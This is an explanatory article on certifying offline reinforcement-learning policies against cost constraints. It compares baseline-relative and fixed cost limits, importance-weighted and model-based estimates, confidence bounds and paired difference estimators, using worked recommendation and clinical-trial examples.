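# Baseline-relative and fixed cost limits in certified offline policy improvement

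## Learning a better policy from logs, and certifying it

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a fixed record of past decisions to compute a rule for making new ones. The organisation that holds the record usually already uses a rule, the one that produced the record, and hopes to replace it with a better one. Before switching, it wants assurance that the new rule will not do unacceptable harm, which can mean more harm than the old rule does or more than a limit set in advance. In either case, the assurance has to be based on decisions the old rule made.

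Suppose a video service recommends one video at each visit, either a familiar one (similar to what the visitor has watched before) or a new one (unlike it). For each visit, the service logs what it knew about the visitor on arrival (the *state*), which kind of video it showed (the *action*), the probability with which it chose that kind, whether the visitor watched to the end, and whether the visitor complained about the content. A *policy* gives each action a probability in each state. A video watched to the end yields a *reward* of 1, and a complaint counts as one unit of harm.

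The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function, a discount factor γ, a distribution over starting states and a horizon (the number of decisions). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. The *discounted return* of a series of visits is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten visits away counts for about a third of a reward today. The learner looks for a policy with a high expected return.

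A policy's *cost* is likewise its expected discounted total of harm. Simão uses the example of an autonomous car to explain why cost should be kept apart from reward. A car rewarded only for arriving soon may drive dangerously, but a car that drives too slowly fails its passenger, and it is hard to combine both concerns in one reward function. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) write costs as negative rewards, which changes only the signs. The *baseline policy*, or behavior policy, is the policy that produced the logs, and the *candidate policy* is its proposed replacement.

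A designer could measure the candidate's cost directly by running it for a month and counting complaints, but that would expose visitors to the harm being measured, which can be grave in medicine or driving. Designers don't always have a faithful simulator to use instead, as *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, and Simão notes that even small inaccuracies in a simulator can lead to real losses. The problem is worse in large systems. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) consider systems such as dialogue services and networks of devices, where one bad policy would run in many places at once. The designer therefore has to estimate the candidate's cost from the baseline's logs, and there are two main ways to do this.

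### Reweighting the logs

The first method keeps the logged outcomes and changes how much each one counts. For example, a log might contain 1,000 visits, all in the same state, where the baseline shows a new video with probability 0.2 and the candidate would show one with probability 0.5. The *importance weight* of a logged action is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the baseline.

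| Action | Baseline | Candidate | Weight | Logged visits | Complaints | Weighted complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar video | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 800 | 16 | 10 |
| New video | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 200 | 12 | 30 |

The baseline drew 28 complaints in 1,000 visits, a cost of 0.028 per visit. New videos are rarer in the logs than they would be under the candidate, so each complaint about one gets a weight of 2.5. The weighted complaints sum to 40, which puts the candidate's estimated cost at 0.040 per visit. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the logging. Any single estimate can still be far off, and *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) attributes this to small logged probabilities. If the baseline had shown new videos only once in a hundred visits, the estimate would have depended mostly on about ten records,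 each with a weight of 50.

The weight of a series of decisions is the product of the weights of its steps. Ten new videos in a row have a weight of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. Such a run happens about once in a thousand series under the candidate, but about once in ten million under the baseline. A log of ordinary size is unlikely to contain one, and if it does, that series will dominate the estimate. The amount of data needed for importance weighting can therefore grow exponentially with the number of decisions, as Guo (2017) warns in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*.

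Two variants of the estimator are partial remedies. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) favors a per-step version, which has lower variance and remains unbiased. The other version divides by the sum of the weights. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this introduces some bias but often cuts the variance substantially, and the estimate still converges to the true value as data accumulate.

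### Estimating a model from counts

On the second route the designer builds a model of the environment and evaluates the candidate inside it. With finitely many states and actions, this takes little more than counting. Write N(x, a) for the number of times the logs show action a in state x, and N(x, a, x′) for the number of those times that state x′ came next. Simão and colleagues estimate the transition probability as

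P̂(x′ | x, a) = N(x, a, x′) / N(x, a),

and the expected reward as the average of the rewards logged for that state and action. Harm works the same way. If 170 of the 200 visitors who saw a new video came back within a week and 30 did not, the model gives those two next states probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and it puts the harm of the action at 12/200 = 0.06.

To find the candidate's cost in the model, the designer solves one equation per state: the cost from a state is the expected immediate harm plus γ times the expected cost from the next state, with the candidate choosing the actions. For the single decision in the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.040, the same number as before. The two methods differ over longer series because a model can join the first half of one visitor's history to the second half of another's, so the candidate's exact sequence of actions need not appear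 in the logs. However, the model relies on the Markov assumption. If complaints depend on something that the state leaves out, the model can be wrong however many visits the service logs. Guo lists the ability to handle partly observable states as a strength of importance weighting.

### Where coverage is poor

Both routes depend on *coverage*, meaning how often the logs contain the states and actions that the candidate would visit. Suppose the baseline had never shown a new video. Every logged visit would then show a familiar video and have weight 0.5/1, so at 2 complaints per hundred visits the estimate would be 0.010. This estimate would leave out the half of the candidate's visits that would show a new video, making the candidate look safer than the baseline. The standard theory of importance weighting therefore requires the baseline to give some probability to everything the candidate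 might do.

A model has a similar gap. With no records, the formula for P̂ divides zero by zero, so the designer has to assume a value. A few records can mislead more, because the formula then gives a number. Three showings without a complaint give an estimated harm of zero, but at 95 percent confidence the complaint rate could be as high as 63 percent.

Optimization makes this worse, because a learner that searches many policies for the best estimate tends to find the ones whose few records happened to turn out well. Simão and colleagues review evidence that the loss of a policy optimized in the estimated model depends on the smallest number of records for any state-action pair, which is almost always zero even on very small tasks. In practice, the resulting policies can perform terribly.

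Some theories avoid the difficulty by assuming good coverage, meaning that a constant limits how much more often any policy could reach a given state and action than the baseline does. Satija and colleagues object that there is no practical way to estimate this constant and that it can be infinite when data are scarce.

### From an estimate to a certificate

The true cost may be higher than an estimate of 0.040, and the estimate alone doesn't show by how much. A one-sided upper confidence bound is a number, computed from the logs, that falls below the true cost with probability at most δ, the *failure probability*. For reward, the designer wants a lower bound instead. The bound is one-sided because there is no harm if the candidate turns out better than estimated.

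Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for the average of m independent quantities, each between 0 and b:

upper bound = average + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

In the video example, the weighted complaints lie between 0 and 2.5, m is 1,000, and δ might be 0.05. The bound is then 0.040 + 0.097 = 0.137. If the service tolerates at most 0.06 complaints per visit, the candidate fails, and it would need about 23,400 logged visits to pass at the same complaint rates. Student's t-test, which uses the observed spread of the data instead of the worst possible spread, gives a bound of 0.055, so the candidate passes. But the t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is doubtful when twelve heavily weighted complaints make up three quarters of the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* reserves the word "safe" for bounds that don't need this approximation.

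A model can also give bounds on a policy's value. One way is to take the policy's worst value across every environment whose transition probabilities and rewards lie within a stated error of the model's estimates, with a larger error where counts are small. Another is the bootstrap, which resamples the logs with replacement many times, refits the model each time, and sets the bound from the spread of the results. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that, on two test problems, approximate model-based bootstrap bounds needed far less data than importance-sampling bounds.

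*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) explains δ by imagining that the whole procedure is run on many complete datasets. At most about 100δ percent of the resulting policies would break the constraint. δ is not the chance that a particular policy is harmful, because a given policy either breaks the constraint or doesn't, and only the data vary.

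That holds for one run of the procedure. If a designer tests k candidates, each at level δ, the failure probability is only guaranteed to be at most kδ. For twenty candidates at δ = 0.05, that bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected a bound on repeated runs from 2δ to kδ, and left open whether a somewhat smaller bound holds when the runs share data.

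### Safe policy improvement and the Seldonian framework

The paper that Thomas was correcting is an early example of *safe policy improvement*, the problem of computing from logs a policy that, with high probability, does at least as well as the baseline. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a floor on performance and a δ, and their algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Simão and colleagues put the baseline's own performance in place of the floor and allow a small shortfall ζ:

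Pr( return of new policy ≥ return of baseline − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Baseline bootstrapping is a family of methods that keep the baseline's choices wherever the logs contain too little evidence to justify a change. Microsoft's *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* gives an overview.

In all of this the only misbehavior that counts is a loss of reward. The 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues removes that restriction. In their *Seldonian* framework, which takes its name from a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, the user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution misbehaves, together with a δ. The designer of the algorithm must then guarantee

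Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the dataset and a(D) is whatever the algorithm a returns for it. The user does not need to know which policies misbehave. It is enough to recognise bad outcomes in a log, for instance by marking the visits that ended in a complaint. Safe policy improvement is then the special case in which g measures the loss of return against the baseline.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to search for a candidate that has high reward and seems likely to pass the later test. It then uses the second part to compute an upper bound on g, and returns the candidate only if the bound is at most zero. One regression algorithm in the paper uses 20 percent of the data for the search and 80 percent for the test. The test needs separate data because a candidate chosen for looking good on some data will still look good when tested on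 the same data. Algorithms that use approximate bounds, such as those from the t-test, are called "quasi-Seldonian".

This test distinguishes a certified policy from one merely trained to respect a constraint. Training alone pushes the estimated cost down to the limit on the training data, with no check afterward. Thomas and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the dose of insulin before a meal and too large a dose causes dangerously low blood sugar. A conventional algorithm, whose reward penalized low blood sugar, often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. It chose from a short list of candidates and divided δ among them, so it did not need to split the data. The constraint was relative to the baseline,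 requiring that low blood sugar be no more frequent than under the initial treatment.

A second comparison uses language models, where the prompt is the state and the reply is the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with Safe RLHF, which maximizes a learned helpfulness score while training the average harm score to stay under a limit. The paper's method trains against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests the resulting model on held-out data. Both methods produced models that met the three loosest of five limits, but only the paper's method did so for the two strictest.

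The comparison used one trial per limit, so it shows that training alone can miss the limit, but not how often. In a separate experiment with δ = 0.1, the tested method had no failures in 30 trials. A method with a true failure rate of 10 percent would have no failures in 30 trials about 4 percent of the time, but these trials used the loosest of the five limits. The certificate covers only the score of a learned harm model on prompts like those in the test set, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the prompts can weaken it.

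A Seldonian algorithm returns *no solution found* when no candidate passes. There may be too little data for the chosen δ, or the user may have asked for something impossible, such as satisfying several definitions of fairness that cannot hold together. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the framework, explains that this answer is needed because users can set the constraint and δ freely. An algorithm that always gave it would satisfy every constraint but be useless, so designers compete to make their algorithms give it less often. In classification experiments by Thomas and colleagues, the fairness constraints held at every sample size, but the algorithms often returned no solution on small samples.

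The framework counts "no solution found" as safe by definition. Thomas and colleagues justify this for cases where a policy is already in place, because the organisation keeps using that baseline as its *fallback*. They concede that the framework may not be viable when there is no fallback and someone must still make a decision.

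## The two cost constraints and when one implies the other

Write C(π) for the cost of a policy π, C_b for the cost of the baseline, and π_D for the policy that an algorithm returns from the logs D. A *baseline-relative constraint* lets the new policy cost no more than the baseline plus a stated *slack* ζ, and it has to hold with high probability:

Pr( C(π_D) ≤ C_b + ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A *fixed limit* has, in place of C_b + ζ, a number d that somebody chose without reference to the baseline:

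Pr( C(π_D) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ.

As before, only the logs vary in these statements, and "no solution found" counts as meeting either constraint. C_b and d are both constants, but the designer knows d exactly and has to estimate C_b.

Research on offline safe reinforcement learning usually uses a fixed cost limit. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a typical definition, which combines a constrained Markov decision process (a Markov decision process with an added cost function) with a threshold κ. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most κ. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) starts from the same formulation and uses the baseline only in a rule that keeps the new policy's behavior close to the logged behavior. Neither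 definition includes a δ, which a certificate would need.

The relative form restates the safe policy improvement guarantee for cost. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that because the guarantee allows slack, the new policy need not be an improvement. Satija and colleagues apply the guarantee to all rewards and costs together, so δ covers the chance that any one of them falls short by more than ζ. They also hold the logs fixed and treat the environment as uncertain. On this Bayesian reading, δ bounds the probability that the particular policy computed from those logs breaks a constraint, but that probability depends on prior beliefs about the environment. The implications below hold on both readings.

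### Headroom

Subtracting the baseline's cost C_b from both sides of C(π) ≤ d gives C(π) − C_b ≤ d − C_b. The right-hand side is the *headroom*, the distance from the baseline's cost up to the limit. A fixed limit is therefore a baseline-relative constraint whose slack equals the headroom, and comparing the headroom with ζ shows which constraint is stricter. If ζ is at most the headroom (C_b + ζ ≤ d), every policy that meets the relative constraint also meets the fixed limit. If the headroom is at most ζ (d ≤ C_b + ζ), every policy that meets the fixed limit also meets the relative constraint. A certificate for the stricter constraint also certifies the looser one with the same failure probability δ.

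In the video example, the baseline draws 0.028 complaints per visit. With a slack of 0.01, the relative constraint allows a cost of up to 0.038. The table compares this bound with three possible fixed limits.

| Fixed limit | Headroom | Stricter constraint | Does the baseline meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 0.032 | Relative | Yes |
| 0.028 | 0 | Fixed | Yes, exactly |
| 0.020 | −0.008 | Fixed | No |

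With positive headroom, the fixed limit lets the service accept some extra harm for more reward. The candidate from the previous section, at an estimated 0.040 complaints per visit, would meet the limit of 0.060 but violate the relative constraint. Which constraint is stricter also depends on the slack. With a slack of 0.04, the relative constraint would allow 0.068, so the fixed limit would be stricter.

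When headroom is zero, the fixed limit is the same as a relative constraint with zero slack. If headroom is negative, the baseline itself exceeds the limit, so no relative constraint with a slack of zero or more can imply the fixed one. The service would have to set a negative slack, requiring the new policy to draw at least 0.008 fewer complaints per visit than the old one.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, infer a fixed cost limit from a baseline-relative one. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cost of the policy from their algorithm WSAC is at most the baseline's cost plus several error terms. One of these terms shrinks as the logs grow, and another shrinks as the penalty on extra cost increases. They conclude that if the baseline is safe, the new policy will be safe too, "(nearly)".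 The qualification matters because the error terms may exceed the headroom of a baseline just under the limit.

The WSAC experiments also suggest that negative headroom is common enough to be a concern. On four simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 1, a policy trained only to imitate the logged behavior had costs of 1.43 and 1.75 on two of the tasks. WSAC's policies had costs below 1 on all four. An algorithm with a relative guarantee can therefore meet a limit that the logged behavior exceeds, but the theorem does not ensure this.

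A designer who relies on the implication needs to know that C_b + ζ is at most d. The logs give a direct estimate of C_b because the baseline produced them. With 28 complaints in 1,000 independent visits, the exact binomial upper bound on C_b is about 0.0402 at a failure probability of 0.025. If that bound holds, a slack of ζ = 0.019 keeps C_b + ζ below the limit of d = 0.060. If the service also certifies the relative constraint with that slack, at a failure probability of 0.025, the candidate meets the fixed limit with a total failure probability of at most 0.05.

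Repeated updates can use up the headroom. Suppose each certified policy becomes the next baseline, and each round allows a slack of 0.01. Starting from 0.028, three rounds can raise the cost to 0.058. A fourth can raise it to 0.068, which exceeds the service's limit of 0.060 even though every round met its relative constraint.

### Slack as a share of the baseline

So far the slack has been an amount. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, define it as a proportion. They have in mind companies that want to improve one outcome without spoiling others, which they call guardrails. A company might send text messages to bring users back, for example, while avoiding a large rise in the cost of sending them. Each outcome lies between 0 and 1. If V(π) is the average of a guardrail outcome under policy π, the new policy has to satisfy

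V(π_D) ≥ (1 + w) V(π₀)

for all guardrails at once, with a chosen probability, which the method checks with a test on reweighted logs. The reference policy π₀ is the status quo, and it need not be the policy that produced the logs. Each guardrail has its own w, which is zero or negative. With w = −0.05, an outcome must keep 95 percent of its baseline value.

Since this rule only limits decreases, the user has to recode a harm as something good before applying it. The obvious choice is "harm avoided", which is 1 minus the harm rate. If the baseline's harm rate is 5 percent, harm avoided is 95 percent. A tolerated relative loss of 5 percent lowers that to 90.25 percent, so the harm rate may rise to 9.75 percent, almost double. If the user instead allowed the harm rate itself to grow by 5 percent, its limit would be 5.25 percent.

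| Baseline harm rate | Ceiling if harm avoided may fall by 5% | Ceiling if harm may grow by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.095% | 0.105% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 5.25% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

For a baseline harm rate b, the slack is 0.05(1 − b) under the first coding and 0.05b under the second. The gap is widest for rare harms. At a baseline of one in a thousand, the first coding lets harm grow about fiftyfold. Slack stated as a fixed amount sets the same limit under both codings, because allowing harm to rise by 0.01 is the same as allowing harm avoided to fall by 0.01.

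Medical statisticians have argued about the same choice for decades. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, revisits a 1958 paper by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps, *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* Sheps recommended measuring a harmful exposure by the relative fall in survival. If the exposure saves nobody, that number is the share of people harmed among those who would otherwise have survived. The same reasoning gives the coding as harm avoided a clear meaning. If the new video policy prevents no complaints, then with w = −0.05 the policy can draw complaints from at most one in twenty of the visitors who would not have complained before. Some users may want that limit, but it doesn't suit a user who takes "5 percent" to mean a small change in the complaint rate.

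Clinical trials show why the choice matters when the baseline differs from what people expected. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is not much worse than standard care. Standard care is the baseline, and the trial's "margin" is the slack. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) discusses the OVIVA trial, which compared oral with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5 percent of patients on standard care, and would accept a rate below 10 percent for the more convenient oral drugs. That limit could mean five percentage points above the baseline rate, or twice the baseline rate. The two readings agree only if the baseline rate is 5 percent. If it is 3 percent, the first allows 8 percent and the second allows 6. By White and colleagues' calculation,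 a trial needs 832 patients in each arm for the doubling margin and 400 for the percentage-point margin.

Partway through the trial, the failure rate across both arms was about 12.5 percent, which the investigators took as the rate under standard care. Adding five points would have set the limit at 17.5 percent, which clinicians might find too strict given the benefits of oral treatment, while doubling the rate would have set it at 25 percent, which they might find too lax. The investigators changed the margin to 7.5 points, with the agreement of the trial's committees. If they had treated "below 10 percent" as a fixed limit, the failure rate under standard care would have exceeded it.

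White and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how the margin will change with the baseline. In their example, the new treatment's failure rate must stay below 4, 10 or 16 percent when the baseline's is 1, 5 or 9 percent, respectively, so the margin is neither a constant amount nor a constant proportion. Adjusting the margin to the observed baseline can raise the error rate, so the test needs a correction. The margin must not be adjusted to the estimated effect of the new treatment. The same holds for logged policies, because a designer who picks ζ after seeing the candidate's estimated cost can make almost any candidate pass, which makes δ meaningless.

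The odds ratio equivalent to a fixed margin also changes with the baseline. By the formula in *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales*, a margin of five percentage points is an odds ratio of 2.1 when the baseline rate is 5 percent and 1.3 when it is 25 percent.

### Where the limit comes from

In a constrained Markov decision process, the limit must be specified in advance. Satija and colleagues call this the "major limitation" of the approach, because users often have no such number. A relative constraint with no slack requires only the logs and a δ, and it can always be satisfied because the baseline satisfies it. A fixed limit may be impossible for any policy to meet. Galesloot and colleagues set a fixed limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state, and have to assume that every state has an action that meets it. Where a state has no such action, their implementation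 uses the actions that come closest.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives examples of unknown limits. A self-driving car may cross into a country with different traffic laws, and nobody knows the safe dose of a new drug before the trials. The paper's algorithm estimates the limit from noisy observations of it while acting, and allows some violations while it learns. Ordinary logs contain no observations of the limit.

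A user who has a number for the limit must still express it in the right units. The 2023 benchmark sums cost over an episode without discounting, whereas the 2026 paper on latent feasibility discounts it. With γ = 0.9, a steady 0.06 complaints per visit gives a discounted total of 0.6 over infinitely many visits. If complaints cluster in the early visits, the discounted total is higher for the same average, so no single conversion is right for every policy. The cost estimate must also be accurate in absolute terms. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that bias in estimated reward may be harmless because the learner only maximizes reward, while estimated cost must be compared with a fixed threshold.

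Setting the limit at zero avoids having to choose a number. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for this where harm means an accident or a wrecked robot, because any positive limit encodes an arbitrary notion of "acceptable risk". Since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that harm almost surely never happens. That is a reasonable goal, but statistics alone cannot show from a finite log that a policy meets it. After 1,000 visits without a complaint, the 95 percent upper bound on the complaint rate is still about 0.003. Any baseline that ever causes harm also has negative headroom against this limit.

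In many other cases, the cost limit already exists and the designer cannot choose it. A law may cap emissions, a budget may cap spending, and a bridge can bear a certain load, whatever the current policy does. Galesloot and colleagues object on these grounds to the word "safe" in safe policy improvement. The term means approximate improvement on a policy that people assume to be safe, with no bound on how safe the result is. If the baseline breaks the law, a slightly better policy may break it too.

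Satija and colleagues report low failure rates, but these are evidence about the relative constraint only. They test their method on a standard task in which an agent crosses a grid with pits, with a fixed limit of about two steps spent in pits. However, they count a failure when the new policy does worse than the baseline, which they built by mixing an optimal policy with a random one. If the baseline spent eight steps in pits and the new policy spent five, the new policy would count as a success despite exceeding the fixed limit.

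Externally set limits can also change. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that most methods assume the training limit will still apply in deployment, although operating conditions may alter it. A certificate for a limit of 0.060 remains valid if the limit rises, but not if it falls. A baseline-relative certificate does not depend on the fixed limit d, so the designer can keep it and recompute the headroom.

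Some limits that look fixed are derived from the baseline. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the user can choose any number as the performance floor, but Thomas and colleagues set it to an empirical estimate of the initial policy's performance in all their experiments. They consider this appropriate for persuading someone to let an algorithm tune a currently fixed policy, because with high confidence performance will not go down. They add that the user could update the floor to match the best policy found so far, which would counter the gradual drift that repeated slack allows.

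A limit copied from the baseline in this way includes the estimation error. With 1,000 visits and a true cost of 0.028, the standard error is about 0.005. The service might well measure 0.033 and certify candidates against that, which would add an unintended slack of 0.005. It might equally measure 0.023, in which case the baseline's true cost would exceed the limit.

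## Certificates from reweighted logs: a cost difference against a cost level

A designer can certify a baseline-relative constraint without knowing the baseline's cost, because the constraint limits only the difference C(π) − C_b, which can be estimated directly from the logs. Let c be the cost logged in one case (for the video service, one visit) and w the importance weight of the logged action. The average of wc over the logs estimates the candidate's cost *level*, C(π), and the average of (w − 1)c estimates the cost *difference*, C(π) − C_b.

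The second average is the first minus the average logged cost, so it adds no information as a point estimate. Its standard error is different, however, because the subtraction happens case by case. If both policies give the logged action the same probability, then w = 1. Such a case adds c to the sum for the level, where random variation in c increases the noise, but adds zero to the sum for the difference, whether or not any harm occurred.

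In the video example, the candidate's weights are 0.625 for familiar videos and 2.5 for new ones, so the factors w − 1 are −0.375 and 1.5. The 16 complaints about familiar videos contribute −6 and the 12 about new videos contribute 18, for an estimated rise of 12 in 1,000, or 0.012. The standard error falls from 0.0089 for the level to 0.0054 for the difference, even though the two policies never agree. With the t-test, the 95 percent upper bound on the rise is about 0.021, so the service could certify a slack of 0.021 from these logs, but not one of 0.01.

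### When the difference is less noisy

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, treat this comparison as a task of its own. They work on recommender systems, where a company deciding whether to release a new policy mostly wants to know how much it would gain over the policy in production. Their method allows for three policies: the target π_t, the production policy π_p, and a logging policy π₀, which often adds randomness to the production policy so that the logs cover more actions. Each logged outcome gets the factor

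( π_t(a | x) − π_p(a | x) ) / π₀(a | x).

When the production policy itself produced the logs, this factor is w − 1.

The variance of a difference depends on how strongly its two parts move together:

Var(wc − c) = Var(wc) + Var(c) − 2 Cov(wc, c).

The difference therefore has a smaller variance than the level exactly when Var(c) < 2 Cov(wc, c). Jeunen and Ustimenko give this condition for any pair of policies. It becomes much simpler if the baseline produced the logs and each case has a cost of 0 or 1. In that case c² = c, so

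Var(c) = C_b(1 − C_b),

Cov(wc, c) = C(π) − C(π)C_b = C(π)(1 − C_b).

Dividing the condition by 1 − C_b gives C(π) > C_b/2, so the difference is less noisy than the level whenever the candidate causes more than half as much harm as the baseline.

The result does not depend on the weights, so it holds however much the policies disagree. It also covers the candidates that might violate a relative constraint, since their costs are close to or above the baseline's. The level estimate is less noisy than the difference estimate only for a candidate that removes more than half of the harm. For example, a candidate that never chooses a harmful action gives every logged harm a weight of zero. Its level estimate is then exactly zero, while the difference estimate still varies with the baseline's own harms. But such a candidate satisfies a relative constraint by a wide margin anyway.

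By the same algebra, pairing the two policies case by case lowers the variance per case by (1 − C_b)(2C(π) − C_b). If both policies have the same cost C, the reduction is C(1 − C), which is the variance of the baseline's cost. There is no such simple formula for costs of varying size, but the designer can compute both sample variances from the logs.

### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose the logs hold 10,000 cases and every action causes harm 5 percent of the time. The baseline and the candidate behave identically in 90 percent of cases. In the other 10 percent, the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate always takes the first. The weight is 1 in the cases where the policies behave identically. In the rest, it is 2 when the baseline took the first action and 0 when it took the second.

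For the level, the mean of w² is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 4) = 1.1. The variance per case is 0.05 × 1.1 − 0.05² = 0.0525, and the standard error over 10,000 cases is 0.0023. For the difference, only the contested cases contribute, where (w − 1)² is always 1. The variance per case is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the standard error is 0.0007.

Suppose the designer wants to certify, with 95 percent confidence, that the candidate raises cost by at most 0.002. With a normal approximation, the number of cases needed is 1.645² times the variance, divided by 0.002². Certifying this from the cost difference takes about 3,400 cases, while certifying it from the cost level takes about 35,500, even if the designer knows that the baseline's cost is exactly 5 percent and can test against 5.2 percent.

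These numbers don't account for power, the chance that a harmless candidate passes. With 3,400 cases, the upper bound equals 0.002 when the estimate is exactly right, so this candidate would pass about half the time. Raising its chance to 80 percent takes about 7,700 cases if we bound the cost difference and 81,100 if we bound the cost level.

Certifying a policy against a fixed limit requires estimating its cost level, but a fixed limit may also leave a wider margin. The table gives the number of cases needed for several requirements, again without adding cases for statistical power.

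| Requirement | Distance from the candidate's cost | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of at most 0.002 over the baseline | 0.002 | 3,400 |
| Fixed limit of 5.2% | 0.002 | 35,500 |
| Fixed limit of 5.5% | 0.005 | 5,700 |
| Fixed limit of 5.65% | 0.0065 | 3,400 |
| Fixed limit of 6% | 0.010 | 1,400 |

A fixed limit above about 5.65 percent is easier to certify than the relative constraint. The standard error of the cost level is √(0.0525/0.005), or about 3.2, times that of the cost difference, so the fixed limit needs less data only when its margin is more than about 3.2 times that of the relative constraint.

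The tenfold advantage in this example depends on small weights. If the baseline took the first action only one time in ten in the contested cases, their weight would be 10, and the variance would be 0.0925 for the level and 0.045 for the difference. Pairing would still reduce the per-case variance by 0.0475, but that is about half of the level's variance instead of nine tenths. The relative certificate would need 30,400 cases and the level certificate 62,600. When a case consists of many decisions, w is a product of many ratios and rarely equals 1, so less of the noise cancels.

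### The choice of bound

Pairing helps most under the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the averaged quantities. In the example, wc runs from 0 to 2 and (w − 1)c from −1 to 1, so both have a range of 2 and pairing gains nothing. An empirical Bernstein bound falls between the two because one of its terms depends on the observed spread and another on the range. The table shows how many cases each bound requires to certify a rise of at most 0.002. The last column assumes the baseline's cost is known.

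| Bound | By the difference | By the level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 3,400 | 35,500 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 24,700 | 108,700 |
| Hoeffding | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

A designer who requires a guarantee that holds at every sample size therefore keeps some of the advantage, provided the bound accounts for the observed spread.

Jeunen and Ustimenko reduce the variance further by subtracting a constant β from every outcome. This keeps the difference unbiased, because w − 1 has an expected value of zero. The best β is the average outcome weighted by (w − 1)². In the example, this β is 0.05 and lowers the variance of the difference only from 0.005 to 0.00475.

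The constant matters much more if the designer records harm avoided, 1 − c, instead of harm. The outcome is then 1 in 95 percent of cases, and the variance of the difference without β is 0.095, nineteen times as large as before. With the best β it is 0.00475 again. The coding of harm affects what a proportional slack means and, unless the estimator includes such a correction, how much data is needed for a certificate.

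### Evidence from simulations and live tests

Jeunen and Ustimenko tested their estimators in two simulations, each repeated 1,000 times. The first used a public simulator of recommendation logs, with 5 to 15 possible actions and between 800 and 1.6 million cases. They trained two policies, one based on logistic regression and one on a random forest, and used a third policy's logs to try to detect which was better. The paired estimators detected the difference more often. The version with the best β had the smallest error, the narrowest intervals and the highest power.

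In the second simulation, an action was a list of five continuous numbers. The target policy's actions were centered on 0.505 and the production policy's on 0.5, so the true difference in reward was 0.005. Separate estimates of the two policies never detected this difference in any setting, while the paired estimators did.

Part of that contrast arises because Jeunen and Ustimenko counted a detection from the separate estimates only when the two confidence intervals did not overlap. That requires a difference larger than the sum of both margins of error, which is stricter than necessary even for independent estimates. The simulations support the narrower intervals, but the gain in power they show is larger than a careful analyst would get.

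The live tests took place on a short-video platform with more than 160 million monthly users. Jeunen and Ustimenko trained one policy to maximize a lower bound on its value and another to maximize a lower bound on its improvement over the production policy. Each then ran for 14 days against a control group.

| Measure | Policy trained on its value (6.4 million users) | Policy trained on the difference (14.8 million users) |
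|---|---|---|
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | −0.04% to +0.06% |
| Engaging users | −0.12% to +0.12% | +0.00% to +0.19% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.14% to +0.32% |

The entries are 95 percent confidence intervals, corrected for the number of measures. The policy trained on the difference has higher estimates for the learned reward and for engaging users, but its intervals overlap with those of the other policy. Its test also had more than twice as many users, which by itself makes an effect easier to detect. The tests show that training on the difference can produce a useful policy, but they do not show that it produces a safer one, because neither test measured how often a certificate fails.

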